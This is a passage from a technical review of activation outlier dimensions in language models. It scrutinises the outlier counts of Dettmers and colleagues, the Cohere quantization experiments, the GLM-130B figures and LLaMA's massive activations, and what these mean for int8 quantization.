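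| fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | −6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

Few dimensions in any model qualify as outliers. In the two largest models, outliers make up about 0.15% and 0.14% of the width. Among the fairseq models, the number of outlier dimensions rises from two to seven as the width grows from 768 to 5,120, so their share of the width falls by about half.

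In the two largest models, the large values recur in every layer and at about three quarters of the tokens, which is strong evidence for channel-wise outliers there. It is also evidence that the dimensions stay fixed across layers, although in any residual network one early write to a column can keep it large in every later layer. We can't tell from the counts whether the dimensions stay fixed across separately trained copies, because Dettmers and colleagues analysed only one copy of each model.

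The outliers also grow in magnitude, with the median value of the most common outlier dimension going from −17 in GPT-J to −40 and −58 in the two largest fairseq models. Normalization limits this growth, since no entry in a row of 5,120 can exceed about 72 in magnitude before the gain and bias are applied. If the gain is close to 1 and the bias is small, an entry of −58 accounts for about two thirds of the row's squared magnitude.

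Most outlier dimensions are one-sided, meaning that their large values are all positive or all negative. All six in the 6.7-billion-parameter model are one-sided, as are six of the seven in the 13-billion-parameter model. The common int8 recipe spaces its levels symmetrically around zero, so it wastes half of them on a one-sided column. Zeropoint quantization shifts the levels to cover the actual range. With one range for the whole table, it raised the perplexity of the 6.7-billion-parameter model only from 13.30 to 13.49, compared with 14.59 for the symmetric recipe.

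### What the 150,000 counts

Dettmers and colleagues did not obtain the 150,000 by adding up outliers one by one. They multiplied the number of tokens in a text, the number of layers and the share of tokens affected, and then counted three places per layer:

$$2{,}048 \times 32 \times 0.75 \approx 50{,}000, \qquad 3 \times 50{,}000 = 150{,}000.$$

Without rounding, the total is 147,456. The six dimensions do not enter the calculation at all. If each of the six crossed the threshold at 75% of tokens, there would be

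$$6 \times 2{,}048 \times 0.75 = 9{,}216$$

outliers per layer in just one of the three places. At that rate, 150,000 outliers would fill about 16 layers, but the model has 32 and the table lists all of them as affected. Counting all 32 layers and all three places gives about 885,000, six times the published figure.

The simplest way to reconcile the numbers is to read the 75% as the share for the most common outlier dimension, with the other five crossing the threshold less often. Dettmers and colleagues support this reading when they describe the shift at 6.7 billion parameters as one outlier recurring in the same dimension at about 75% of tokens. Alternatively, the 150,000 may be the number of affected rows. The model has 2,048 × 32 × 3 = 196,608 rows in the three places, and 75% of them is again 147,456. Counting rows would suit the paper's purpose, since one outlier is enough to spoil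 a row's int8 step size. On either reading, the six dimensions hold between about 147,000 and 885,000 outliers per text.

The input to the attention output projection is the concatenated output of the separate attention heads, so its columns do not correspond to hidden dimensions. An outlier can therefore be in the same hidden dimension in all three places only if the count uses this projection's output. But int8 conversion is sensitive to outliers in the input.

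Dettmers and colleagues introduce their analysis by saying that a 13-billion-parameter model has up to 150,000 outliers per text in at most seven dimensions, but that figure fits only the 6.7-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, with 40 layers and 73% of tokens affected, their formula gives 2,048 × 40 × 0.73 × 3, or about 179,000.

### How much of the concentration the rule builds in

Dettmers and colleagues write that all 150,000 outliers occur in only six dimensions. This follows from how they calculated the number. They first selected the dimensions where large values recur, then included only those dimensions in the calculation, so the total excludes any outliers in the other 4,090.

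The rule can exclude many outliers. A dimension that crosses the threshold at 5% of tokens in every layer would have about 9,800 outliers per text across the three places and still fail the rule. Fifteen such dimensions would have about as many outliers as the whole 150,000. Massive activations usually fail too, because they appear at fewer than 123 tokens, which is 6% of a 2,048-token text, so the rule leaves out what may be the largest values in the model.

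How much this matters depends on how often ordinary dimensions cross the threshold. The other 4,090 dimensions contain about 804 million entries per text in the three places, so even a low crossing rate produces many outliers. The table shows the share of outliers that fall in the six dimensions at different crossing rates, calculated for both the low and high ends of the range for the number of outliers in those six.

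| Rate at which other entries cross the threshold | Outliers outside the six dimensions | Share of the six, if they hold 147,000 | Share of the six, if they hold 885,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 804,000 | 15% | 52% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 65% | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 | 95% | 99% |

There is some reason to think the true rate is low. If ordinary entries followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which would fit a usual range of −3.5 to 3.5, only about two of the 804 million would exceed 6 in magnitude. The six dimensions would then hold nearly all the outliers. But real activations need not follow a normal distribution, and the table shows that a tail of one entry in 10,000 is enough to affect that share.

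The int8 method of Dettmers and colleagues keeps a column in 16-bit if even one of its values exceeds the threshold, whether or not outliers recur there. They write that at most seven columns meet this condition in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If they measured this directly, it would settle the question, because no other column would contain any outlier. But seven is also the number of dimensions that pass the recurrence rule in the 13-billion-parameter model, so they may have carried the figure over from that stricter definition.

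Their description of small models suggests that stray outliers exist. In the smallest model, at least one outlier appeared in a single layer and failed the rule, and they say that outliers in small models occur only sometimes and in some layers. These models are a poor guide to the larger ones, but they show that the rule and the looser definition can select different columns.

The rule also gives different outlier counts in other model families. Sun and colleagues based their search for outlier columns in LLaMA2 on this rule, but also required a column to pass in more than 90 of 100 texts. Even with that extra condition, they found 10 and 25 columns, compared with six and seven in fairseq models of about the same size. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, found none in decoders they trained themselves.

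### Zeroing the outlier dimensions

Dettmers and colleagues also tested whether the models use the outlier dimensions, in two ways. In one test, they set the dimensions to zero just before the attention projections and measured how sharply each token then directed its attention. An attention block gives each token a set of weights that sum to 1 over the tokens it can read from, and the researchers used the largest weight as their measure. They did this one layer at a time and passed the unaltered values on, so that damage in one layer would not affect the next. In the other test, they let the altered hidden states continue through the model and measured perplexity.

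Removing the outlier dimensions lowered the largest attention weight from about 40% to about 20% on average, and raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, an increase of that size would take perplexity from 13.3 to between 93 and 146. As a control, the researchers zeroed seven randomly chosen dimensions, which lowered the largest attention weight by at most 0.3% and raised perplexity by only 0.1%.

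The effect of removing outlier dimensions on attention does not depend on model size. Removing the one outlier dimension of the smallest GPT-2 lowers the largest attention weight from 45% to 19%, a bigger drop than in the fairseq models with 6.7 billion parameters (35% to 13%) and 13 billion parameters (37% to 16%). GPT-J has the biggest drop, from 55% to 10%, although its outliers affect only 28% of tokens. The smallest fairseq model has the smallest drop, from 32% to 24%.

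The control matches the number of dimensions but not the size of their values. Zeroing an ordinary column changes each row slightly, but zeroing a column that stays near −40 removes a large, almost constant number that the model's weights have adapted to. The damage could come from losing that constant or from losing information that varies between tokens. Replacing the column with its average value would distinguish these causes. Sun and colleagues did this for massive activations and found that using the average preserved performance, while using zero destroyed it.

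As with BERT, the damage gives no information about how many outliers lie elsewhere.

### Perplexity or size?

Dettmers and colleagues argue that the number of outlier dimensions follows a model's perplexity more closely than its size. They write that the number is "strictly monotonic" in perplexity, which would mean that every improvement in perplexity brings more outlier dimensions. In his blog post, Dettmers makes the stronger claim that it is strictly proportional to perplexity.

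Their table does not support this. From the worst perplexity to the best, the outlier counts are 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The count never falls as perplexity improves, but it stays at two across four models with perplexities from 26.0 to 21.0, and it is six for both GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter fairseq model. The count is not proportional to the improvement in perplexity either. Between the 2.7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter fairseq models, perplexity improves by 13% while the count rises by 40%.

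Only one pair of models supports perplexity over size as the explanation for the outlier count. When the ten models are ordered by size, the count falls only once, from four in the 1.3-billion-parameter fairseq model to two in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Within each family, larger models always have better perplexity, so size and perplexity predict the same trend. The two models also have different training data. Artetxe and colleagues trained the fairseq models largely on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is also the source of C4. The fairseq models may therefore have an advantage on C4 that has little to do with their capability.

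The shares of layers and tokens affected are less regular than the number of dimensions. They fall from 64% of layers and 47% of tokens in the 1.3-billion-parameter fairseq model to 52% and 18% in the 2.7-billion-parameter one, although the larger model has better perplexity. Dettmers and colleagues describe the trend in these shares as smooth when plotted against perplexity, but the line through their ten models has nine segments, so it can pass through all ten points whatever pattern they make.

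### The threshold at 6.7 billion parameters

The paper also popularized the idea that outliers suddenly become a problem at a particular scale. Dettmers and colleagues report that between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected jumps from 65% to 100% and the share of tokens from 35% to 75%. They call this a phase shift and say that int8 quantization begins to fail at the same point.

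The jump is between GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and a fairseq model with 6.7 billion. The two models differ in design, training software and data as well as size. The next smaller fairseq model has 2.7 billion parameters, so among the fairseq models the shift could occur anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion. With only one trained model at each size, there is also no way to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

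The link between outliers and quantization is weaker than it appears. The following table shows how the perplexity of the fairseq models on C4 changes after int8 conversion, with and without the outlier columns kept in 16-bit. Both conversions use a separate step size for each row of activations and each column of weights.

| Parameters | Original | Int8 | Increase | Int8 with outlier columns in 16-bit |
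|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 25.65 | 35.84 | 40% | 25.83 |
| 1.3B | 15.91 | 16.82 | 6% | 15.93 |
| 2.7B | 14.43 | 14.98 | 4% | 14.44 |
| 6.7B | 13.30 | 14.13 | 6% | 13.24 |
| 13B | 12.45 | 16.48 | 32% | 12.45 |

Int8 reduces the accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter model no more than that of the 1.3-billion model, even though outliers affect every layer of the larger one. The sharp loss comes at 13 billion, where the share of layers and tokens affected is almost the same as at 6.7 billion but the median value of the most common outlier has grown from −40 to −58. This fits the view of Dettmers and colleagues that the size of the outliers is the main reason for the failure. It does not fit a sudden failure at 6.7 billion, which comes from accuracy tests on OPT. The match between that failure and outliers reaching every layer therefore combines outlier counts from one family of models with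 accuracy scores from another. The 125-million model doesn't fit the pattern, since int8 damages it more than any other model.

The table's last column is the best evidence that outlier columns cause the damage, because keeping those columns in 16-bit removes almost all of it at every size. But the method exempts every column that contains an outlier, whether or not the outlier recurs. It would work just as well if some of the damage came from scattered outliers, as long as few columns were exempted.

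In later models, outliers do not necessarily get worse with scale. In *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024), OPT-6.7B is the only tested model whose performance suffers from outliers under plain int8 conversion, while Command-R, with 35 billion parameters, loses almost nothing. Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters, and the largest lost only about a quarter of a percent on average across eight tasks after conversion to int8. They also point to BLOOM-176B, which is far above the supposed threshold of 6.7 billion parameters but easier to quantize than OPT-175B. The threshold therefore describes the models that Dettmers and colleagues studied, not large models in general.

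### What the blog post adds

Much of the mechanism that people associate with the paper comes from Dettmers's blog post, which he calls a more speculative version of the paper. He writes that many of the post's additional findings were too hard to verify robustly for the paper, and advises readers to take them "with a grain of salt".

In the post, Dettmers proposes that layers coordinate through the outlier dimensions. In small models, the position of the outliers can change between layers and between batches of text. About 60% of layers share an outlier dimension at 2.7 to 6 billion parameters, and all of them do at 6.7 billion. The paper's table gives similar figures of 52% and 62% for models of 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. Dettmers also reports magnitudes of about 15 for a 6-billion model, 60 for a 13-billion model and 95 for OPT-66B, which he takes as a sign that the rapid growth is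 temporary. A simple explanation is that normalization limits the magnitude, and this limit rises only with the square root of the width.

Dettmers also suggests a purpose for the outliers. He thinks that a transformer has one stream of processing that learns features of the input and another that removes features it doesn't need. A dimension that is always large and always has the same sign would make removal easy. In his example, a token has the values 0, 1, −60 and 4, and the next layer multiplies them by a matrix of weights. The outlier, −60, has a weight of 1 for outputs to be removed and −1 for outputs to be kept, and all the other weights are −1. The removed outputs come to −65 and the kept outputs to 55. A softmax, which turns scores into shares that sum to 1, then gives the removed outputs almost exactly 0 and splits the total evenly between the two kept outputs.

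The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that a network could use an outlier this way. Dettmers offers other observations that would fit, but gives no measurements for them. For example, he says that attention becomes very sparse after the shift, and that researchers can remove fewer than 5% of the weights in feed-forward blocks without serious damage, compared with about 30% in other language models. The proposal also requires a column's sign to be stable, since a value that is sometimes −60 and sometimes 60 would remove an output at one token and boost it at another. The paper's table supports this for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, where all six outlier dimensions are one-sided, but not for the 762-million-parameter GPT-2, where neither of the two outlier dimensions is one-sided.

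## Attempts to reproduce the count

Two groups looked for outlier dimensions in their own large models around the time of the 2022 counts or soon after, and got opposite results. Ahmadian and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, applied the 2022 rule and found no outlier dimensions. The developers of GLM-130B, a bilingual model from Tsinghua University, wrote that about 30% of its dimensions may hold outliers. Neither result refutes the claim that outliers concentrate in a few fixed dimensions, because the Cohere models have hardly any large values and the 30% figure conflicts with another figure in the appendix where it appears.

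### One architecture, many training recipes

Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere wanted to know why int8 quantization degrades OPT-175B so much more than BLOOM-176B. The two models differ in design, data, hardware and optimization, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. The team therefore kept one design and changed only how they trained it. Their models are decoders with LayerNorm before each block and a plain GELU feed-forward block, much like OPT and fairseq.

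They varied four settings:

- Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1.
- Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, was on or off.
- Dropout, which zeroes a random share of each block's output during training, was 0, 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8.
- The number format was fp16 or bf16. Both use 16 bits, but fp16 has five bits for the exponent and bf16 has eight, so very small numbers are more likely to become zero in fp16.

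They trained each 6-billion-parameter variant for 75,000 steps, about 39 billion tokens at their batch size. They then converted the weights and activations to int8 and compared scores on eight language tasks. After that, they used the best settings (bf16, weight decay of 0.1, clipping and no dropout) to train models of 410 million, 6 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters to convergence.

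The table gives the average change in task scores after int8 conversion and the outlier counts under two rules explained below. Each row uses the best value for any setting it does not mention. The changes in the last two rows are averages calculated the same way from the published raw scores.

| Model | Change after int8 | Outlier dimensions, threshold 4.2 | Outlier dimensions, four standard deviations |
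|---|---|---|---|
| 6B, bf16, weight decay 0.1 | +0.3% | 0 | 2 |
| 6B, bf16, weight decay 0.01 | +0.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 6B, fp16, weight decay 0.1 | −0.8% | 0 | 2 |
| 6B, fp16, weight decay 0.01 | −1.7% | 6 | 8 |
| 6B, no clipping, weight decay 0.1 | −0.1% | 0 | 2 |
| 6B, no clipping, weight decay 0.01 | −0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 6B, no clipping, weight decay 0.001 | −1.4% | 0 | 2 |
| 6B, dropout 0.1 | +0.3% | 0 | 2 |
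| 6B, dropout 0.4 | −0.3% | 0 | 2 |
| 6B, dropout 0.8 | −0.6% | 0 | 1 |
| 6B, fully trained | −0.6% | 0 | 7 |
| 410M, fully trained | −0.8% | 1 | 55 |

In a summary of the work, Ahmadian and colleagues say that fp16 is the setting that matters most. Low weight decay also hurts, but clipping offsets the harm. At a weight decay of 0.001, adding clipping changed a 1.4% loss to a 0.4% gain.

These effects are small, and each comes from a single training run. One of the eight tasks has only 100 questions, so one answer moves the average by about 0.2%. In the row for fp16 with weight decay of 0.1, three more wrong answers on that task explain most of the drop. The result for fp16 with weight decay of 0.01 is more reliable, because over half of the drop comes from a 4.3-point fall on LAMBADA, a larger test of predicting a passage's last word.

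The 52-billion-parameter model's scores barely changed. The paper variously reports the average change as a loss of 0.24%, a loss of 0.26% and a gain of 0.08%. The raw scores match the gain, which comes from one extra correct answer on the 100-question task. On LAMBADA and two other tasks, the model lost 0.01%, compared with about 42% for OPT-66B. The OPT figure comes from tests by Dettmers and colleagues, not from a rerun, but differences in test setup are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

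### No outlier dimensions at a threshold of 6

Ahmadian and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier only if it passed the 2022 rule in all 20 texts they took at random from C4. With the original threshold of 6, they found no outlier dimensions in any 6-billion-parameter variant or any fully trained model.

They then wrote to Dettmers and colleagues and tried several adaptations of the rule. In one, they lowered the magnitude threshold to 4.2 so that exactly one dimension passed in their 410-million-parameter model. The 2022 paper had chosen its layer and token thresholds in the same way, so the single dimension in that row of the table again results from the choice of threshold. At 4.2, most variants still had no outlier dimensions. The exception was fp16 with weight decay of 0.01, which had six that affected about 68% of tokens and 66% of layers. Int8 also damaged this variant most,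 but the variant with weight decay of 0.001 and no clipping lost almost as much and had no outlier dimensions.

Ahmadian and colleagues also replaced the fixed threshold with one set four standard deviations above the mean of the token's own row. By this rule, the 410-million model has 55 outlier dimensions and the fully trained 6-billion model has seven, though int8 barely affects either. The rule also gives the same count for the fp16 and bf16 variants with weight decay of 0.1. They concluded that the number of outlier dimensions did not clearly track sensitivity to quantization.

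#### Is the zero real?

The paper reports no outlier count for OPT or fairseq from the same code, so a count of zero could reflect a difference in procedure. However, Ahmadian and colleagues also measured rounding error directly, which does not depend on a rule for counting outliers. In an example layer, int8 rounding error at the input to the attention projections was 27.7 times larger in OPT's 6.7-billion-parameter model than in their own.

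That ratio says something about the size of the largest values. Rounding to evenly spaced levels gives a typical error of the step size divided by $\sqrt{12}$, so for a row with largest magnitude $M$:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} \approx \frac{M}{127\sqrt{12}} \approx \frac{M}{440}.$$

OPT's largest entries in that layer are therefore roughly 28 times as large as the Cohere model's. This OPT model has 4,096 dimensions and, as the next part explains, gains of 1, so normalization limits its entries to about 64 before the bias is added. By this estimate, the Cohere model's largest entries are typically no more than about 2.3.

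The same comparison explains how one model can have either zero or seven outlier dimensions. The standard deviation within a row should be close to 1 in OPT, which is 1.8 times its value in the Cohere model. The Cohere value is therefore about 0.55, and four standard deviations are about 2.2. A column can pass the four-standard-deviation test for most tokens and still be far below 6.

The count of zero therefore appears to be real, in that these models have no columns like OPT's. The models could still have massive activations, which the 2022 rule usually misses and which would raise the average rounding error only a little.

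### OPT's LayerNorm gains are all 1

Ahmadian and colleagues also compared the gains of the LayerNorm that feeds the attention block. In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, every gain is exactly 1.0, while the biases vary. The value looks hard-coded, but they found no mention of such a decision in OPT's paper or code.

The BERT studies traced outlier dimensions to unusual gains and biases, but the test that Kovaleva and colleagues used cannot single out any dimension when all the gains are equal. Raman and colleagues give a related explanation for LLaMA and GPT-2. They found that the gains create the outlier channels and that the standardization step before them adds none. Replacing the suspect gains with the average gain left fewer outlier channels. Neither explanation, as it stands, can apply to OPT, although OPT is the standard example of a model family that int8 quantization damages.

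Outliers can therefore occur without unusual gains. With a gain of 1, a normalized entry is the standardized value plus the bias. If OPT has columns with values near 60, either the bias is that large or the attention and feed-forward blocks have already made the column dominate its row in the hidden state. Ahmadian and colleagues report nothing unusual about the biases.

OPT can still treat columns differently when its gains are all 1. The next weight matrix multiplies each normalized column by its own set of weights, so a network can move a gain into those weights without changing the result. Doing so changes only the size of the activation in between, which int8 has to store.

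Across models, the spread of the gains does not predict how well a model converts to int8. BLOOM's gains vary five times as much as the Cohere model's, and OPT's do not vary at all, but BLOOM is more robust than OPT. Within one design, gains can still matter. In the Cohere experiments, the gains varied twice as much with fp16 as with bf16. In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), applying weight decay to the gains of a newly trained 125-million-parameter OPT with a modified attention block reduced the largest value in the attention output from 32.8 to 7.9 on average, while perplexity rose only from 15.43 to 15.53.

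### GLM-130B: 30% or two dimensions?

GLM-130B has 130 billion parameters and 12,288 hidden dimensions. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) compressed the model's weights but left its activations in 16-bit. Dettmers and colleagues had kept about 0.1% of dimensions in 16-bit, but Zeng and colleagues judged this method far less efficient for a model with "about 30% outliers" in its activations.

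Their appendix states that 30% of the dimensions may contain outliers, based on a plot of one segment of the model. It also states that 99.98% of the dimensions in a hidden state stay below 6, while "those two outlying dimensions" can reach 50 or even more than 100. Two of 12,288 dimensions is 0.016%, which fits the second statement if it describes the full hidden state, but 30% would be 3,686 dimensions. The two statements cannot both be true of the same table at the same threshold.

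Zeng and colleagues may have used a different threshold for the 30%. They don't state one, and a low enough threshold would produce any share. Their wording is also ambiguous, since the sentence about 99.98% mentions both "values" and "dimensions". If 0.02% of values exceed 6, a text of 2,048 tokens contains about 5,000 such values. Two columns that are large at every token would account for 4,096 of these. The remaining 900 or so (at most about 2,200 if the percentage is rounded) could not cover the 3,686 different dimensions that make up 30%. So this reading fails unless the two columns are large only some of the time.

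The plot suggests other explanations. It divides 4,096 rows into 128 bins of 32 dimensions each. If a bin lights up when any of its dimensions has an outlier, 30% of the bins could correspond to as little as 1% of the dimensions. But Zeng and colleagues reordered the rows to make the 30% easier to see. If they did this before binning, the outlier dimensions would fall into neighbouring bins and the 30% figure would be about right.

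The number 4,096 also doesn't match the paper's description of the model. The caption describes it as a parallel segment, the part of the 12,288 hidden dimensions that one processor handles. But the paper describes splitting the model across four processors in training and eight when running it, which would give segments of 3,072 or 1,536. One eighth of the feed-forward block's inner width (8/3 × 12,288 = 32,768) is exactly 4,096, so the plot may show the inside of a feed-forward block, where outliers could be more spread out, while the two dimensions belong to the hidden state. This would reconcile the statements, but it contradicts the caption, and the appendix does not include enough detail to confirm it.

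The two-dimension statement is better supported than the other because it includes a threshold and magnitudes. The magnitudes are also plausible. GLM-130B normalizes after each block, so with a gain near 1 no entry can exceed about 111 in magnitude. An entry of 100 would make up over 80% of its row's squared magnitude. If only two dimensions are involved, keeping them in 16-bit would have added as little overhead as in OPT, but Zeng and colleagues do not report trying it.

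### Why the counts disagree

#### The threshold

An outlier count based on a fixed threshold can change without affecting the model's output. As with OPT's gains, scale can move from a LayerNorm into the weights applied to its output. Halving every gain and bias and doubling those weights turns a column of 10s into a column of 5s, which no longer counts as an outlier, although int8 rounding causes the same relative error.

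For this reason, Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, rejected an absolute threshold and called a channel an outlier if its average magnitude was more than six times the average for all activations at that point in the model. With this rule they found outlier channels in a 1-billion-parameter model of their own, and activations in Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B showed the same pattern. Raw magnitudes differ enough between models to make a fixed threshold awkward. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximum activations of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

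The choice of threshold explains why the same Cohere model can be counted as having zero or seven outlier dimensions. It does not explain why the largest entries are about 60 times the standard deviation of a row in OPT but about four times in the Cohere model.

#### The tensor

Outliers are more common in some of a model's activation tables, called tensors, than in others. Nrusimha and colleagues found outlier channels mostly where a block reads from the hidden state, and none at the input to the last feed-forward matrix. Dettmers and colleagues excluded that input.

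Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OSC*, counted a value in Qwen3-8B as an outlier if it was more than five times the average magnitude in its layer. They divided the columns into groups of 16, 32 or 64 and measured how often the largest outlier in a group falls in the same column from token to token.

| Where Zhang and colleagues measured | Outlier tokens whose largest value is in the group's most common column |
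|---|---|
| Input to the attention projections | 60–80% |
| Input to the attention output projection | 40–50% |
| Input to the gate and up projections | 60–70% |
| Input to the down projection | 20–35% |

In a group of 32, an arbitrary column would hold the largest value about 3% of the time, so this is good evidence of fixed positions in a LLaMA-style model. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama3-8B. But these percentages don't measure how concentrated the outliers are across all columns. Qwen3-8B has 128 groups of 32 columns, and the researchers chose a threshold low enough that most groups would contain outliers, so the outliers above it are spread over at least dozens of columns, not six. The measure also favours groups with few outliers, since a group with only one outlier token scores 100%.

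*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports down projection outliers in a limited set of dimensions in a few early and late layers, which seems to conflict with this finding. The two findings are compatible if the paper's "abnormally large" values are much rarer than values five times the average. A few columns could hold the most extreme values while moderate outliers occur almost anywhere.

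Some outliers do not appear in the hidden state. Qwen3-8B normalizes its key vectors, which are used to compute attention weights, and *HiFA4* (2026) traces an outlier in the first layer to this step. The value in channel 51 is only about 1.08 before normalization, but dividing by a small RMS and multiplying by a gain of about 34 raises it to about 155. All other layers are in the normal range. A count at the input to the key projection would miss this outlier, and the 2022 rule would reject it anyway because it affects only one layer.

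#### The tokens and texts

Ahmadian and colleagues required a dimension to pass in all 20 texts, while Sun and colleagues required more than 90 of 100 for LLaMA2. The first rule is much stricter. A dimension that passes in 95% of texts would meet it only about 36% of the time, but would meet the second about 97% of the time. The stricter rule could miss some borderline dimensions, but not columns like those in the larger fairseq models, where outliers affect every layer and about three quarters of tokens. The rounding errors also show that the Cohere models have no such columns.

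The choice of tokens can matter more than the number of texts. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that dimension 788 holds 32% of the variance in Llama-3.1's hidden state. The outlier appeared at ordinary content tokens but not at the control token where the paper measured the model's decisions. Raman and colleagues found the largest massive activation in LLaMA3.1-8B in the same dimension, about −300 at the first token of the text. Leaving out that token could easily give a much smaller maximum for the same model. This may be why *Model Internal Sleuthing* found a maximum of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, although that is a different release.

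#### The training recipe and the architecture

Ahmadian and colleagues provide the only evidence here that isolates the effect of the training recipe. Within one architecture, fp16 with low weight decay produced six dimensions above 4.2, and most other recipes produced none. Stopping training early is unlikely to explain the low counts. In a model trained on 50 billion tokens, Nrusimha and colleagues found that outlier channels appear early, quickly become common and then decline to a plateau. The fully trained Cohere models also had none at a threshold of 6.

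However, no recipe that Ahmadian and colleagues tried reproduced outliers like OPT's. Even their worst variant had no outlier dimensions at a threshold of 6 and lost only 1.7% after int8 conversion. The experiment shows that a large model need not develop outlier columns, but it doesn't identify which choice produced OPT's. GLM-130B's developers used fp16, weight decay of 0.1, clipping and dropout of 0.1. This is close to a Cohere variant that had no outlier dimensions even at a threshold of 4.2, yet they report two dimensions with values of 50 or more, which makes it harder to attribute outliers to fp16 alone.

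GLM-130B also differs from the Cohere models in almost everything else, including its size, data, training objective, gated feed-forward block and normalization placement. Any of these could be responsible. Ahmadian and colleagues deliberately left the architecture unchanged, so their experiment cannot show whether architecture matters.

### What a count of zero shows

The 52-billion-parameter model has no outlier dimensions by the same rule, although it is almost eight times the size at which the 2022 paper placed the shift. This refutes one version of the claim, that every language model develops outlier dimensions once it is large enough.

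The paper does not test whether outliers concentrate in a few dimensions in models that have them. In a model with no values above the threshold, the concentration share is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Only one Cohere variant had outlier dimensions at 4.2. It had only six, which fits the claim, but the recurrence rule selected those six, and the paper does not report how many other values crossed the threshold.

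The 30% figure for GLM-130B, if confirmed, would be a more serious challenge, because thousands of dimensions in a single model would hold outliers. To confirm it, someone would need to count every value in the hidden state above a stated threshold and report what share falls in the top few dimensions. Neither Ahmadian and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues report that share. Zhang and colleagues instead measure how stable the positions are within groups.

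## Evidence from tracing spikes through layers in OPT-style and LLaMA-style models

Tracing a large value through the layers shows which block produced it and which block later cancels it, which a count of large values cannot show. In OPT, a few hidden dimensions have large values at most tokens in the input to each block. In LLaMA, the most extreme values occur at only one or a few tokens and are produced by one or two early feed-forward blocks. In both models, the large values occur in fixed hidden dimensions.

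### OPT: the same columns at most tokens

*Tender* (Lee, Lee and Sim, 2024), which proposes a quantization method, plots activations from OPT-6.7B. In layer 8, the inputs to the attention projections and to the first feed-forward matrix have very large values in a few hidden dimensions, while the weights that multiply them have a fairly even range. The paper's heatmaps of the attention input in several layers all have vertical stripes, which are columns that stay strongly positive or negative from token to token.

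Unlike the 2022 counts, these plots come from OPT itself, but they show only where the outliers are, not their share. The heatmaps cover dimensions 2300 to 3000 of 4,096, and the colour scale stops at ±4, so a column at 5 looks the same as a column at 60.

Lee and colleagues attribute the fixed positions to large LayerNorm weights in the same dimensions across layers. In OPT-6.7B those weights cannot be the gains, because Ahmadian and colleagues found that every gain they checked equals 1. The large weights could be the biases, or those dimensions could already be large in the hidden state before LayerNorm.

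A quantization test supports the heatmaps and doesn't depend on a plotting window or an outlier threshold. Lee and colleagues converted activations to int8 with one step size for the whole table, one per row (token), or one per column (hidden dimension), and measured perplexity in each case.

| Step size | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit) | 10.86 | 10.13 | 5.47 | 4.88 |
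| One for the table | 26.73 | about 4,000 | 8.54 | 51.45 |
| One per row | 20.02 | about 3,000 | 5.58 | 4.94 |
| One per column | 10.87 | 10.13 | 5.48 | 4.89 |

Using a separate step for each row removes almost all of the damage in LLaMA2-13B but less than half of it in OPT-6.7B. This is what one would expect if few rows contain outliers in LLaMA but most do in OPT. Using a separate step for each column repairs both families.

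Quantizing to 4 bits with one step size per row also fails in LLaMA2-7B, where perplexity rises to about 1,000, compared with 7.73 with one step size per column. LLaMA's columns therefore also differ in range, which is consistent with the 10 outlier columns that Sun and colleagues found in that model.

### LLaMA: two dimensions at the starting token

Sun and colleagues looked for massive activations by running each model on 100 texts of 4,096 tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, these activations appeared only in dimensions 2100 and 4743, and only at the starting token, whatever word it was. In one hidden state, their magnitudes are 1,264 and 781, and the next largest is 51. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in dimensions 1415 and 2533, both at the starting token and at the first period or newline.

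In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, the spikes occur only at the starting token. In Mixtral-8x7B, LLaMA2-70B and Phi-2, they also occur at delimiters and at words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of".

The values hardly change between texts. Across the 100 texts, the larger one in LLaMA2-13B averages −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of 14.6. This stability would be weaker evidence if every text began with the same BOS token. A decoder computes the first token's row without access to later text, so that row would be identical each time, and the 100 texts would amount to one observation. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out the BOS token, which let the starting word vary.

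Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested the starting position more thoroughly by placing every token in a model's vocabulary there. In LLaMA2-13B, 31,889 of 32,000 tokens produced massive activations. The exceptions were mostly characters that rarely appeared in its training data. The share was above 98% in each of seven LLaMA and Qwen models.

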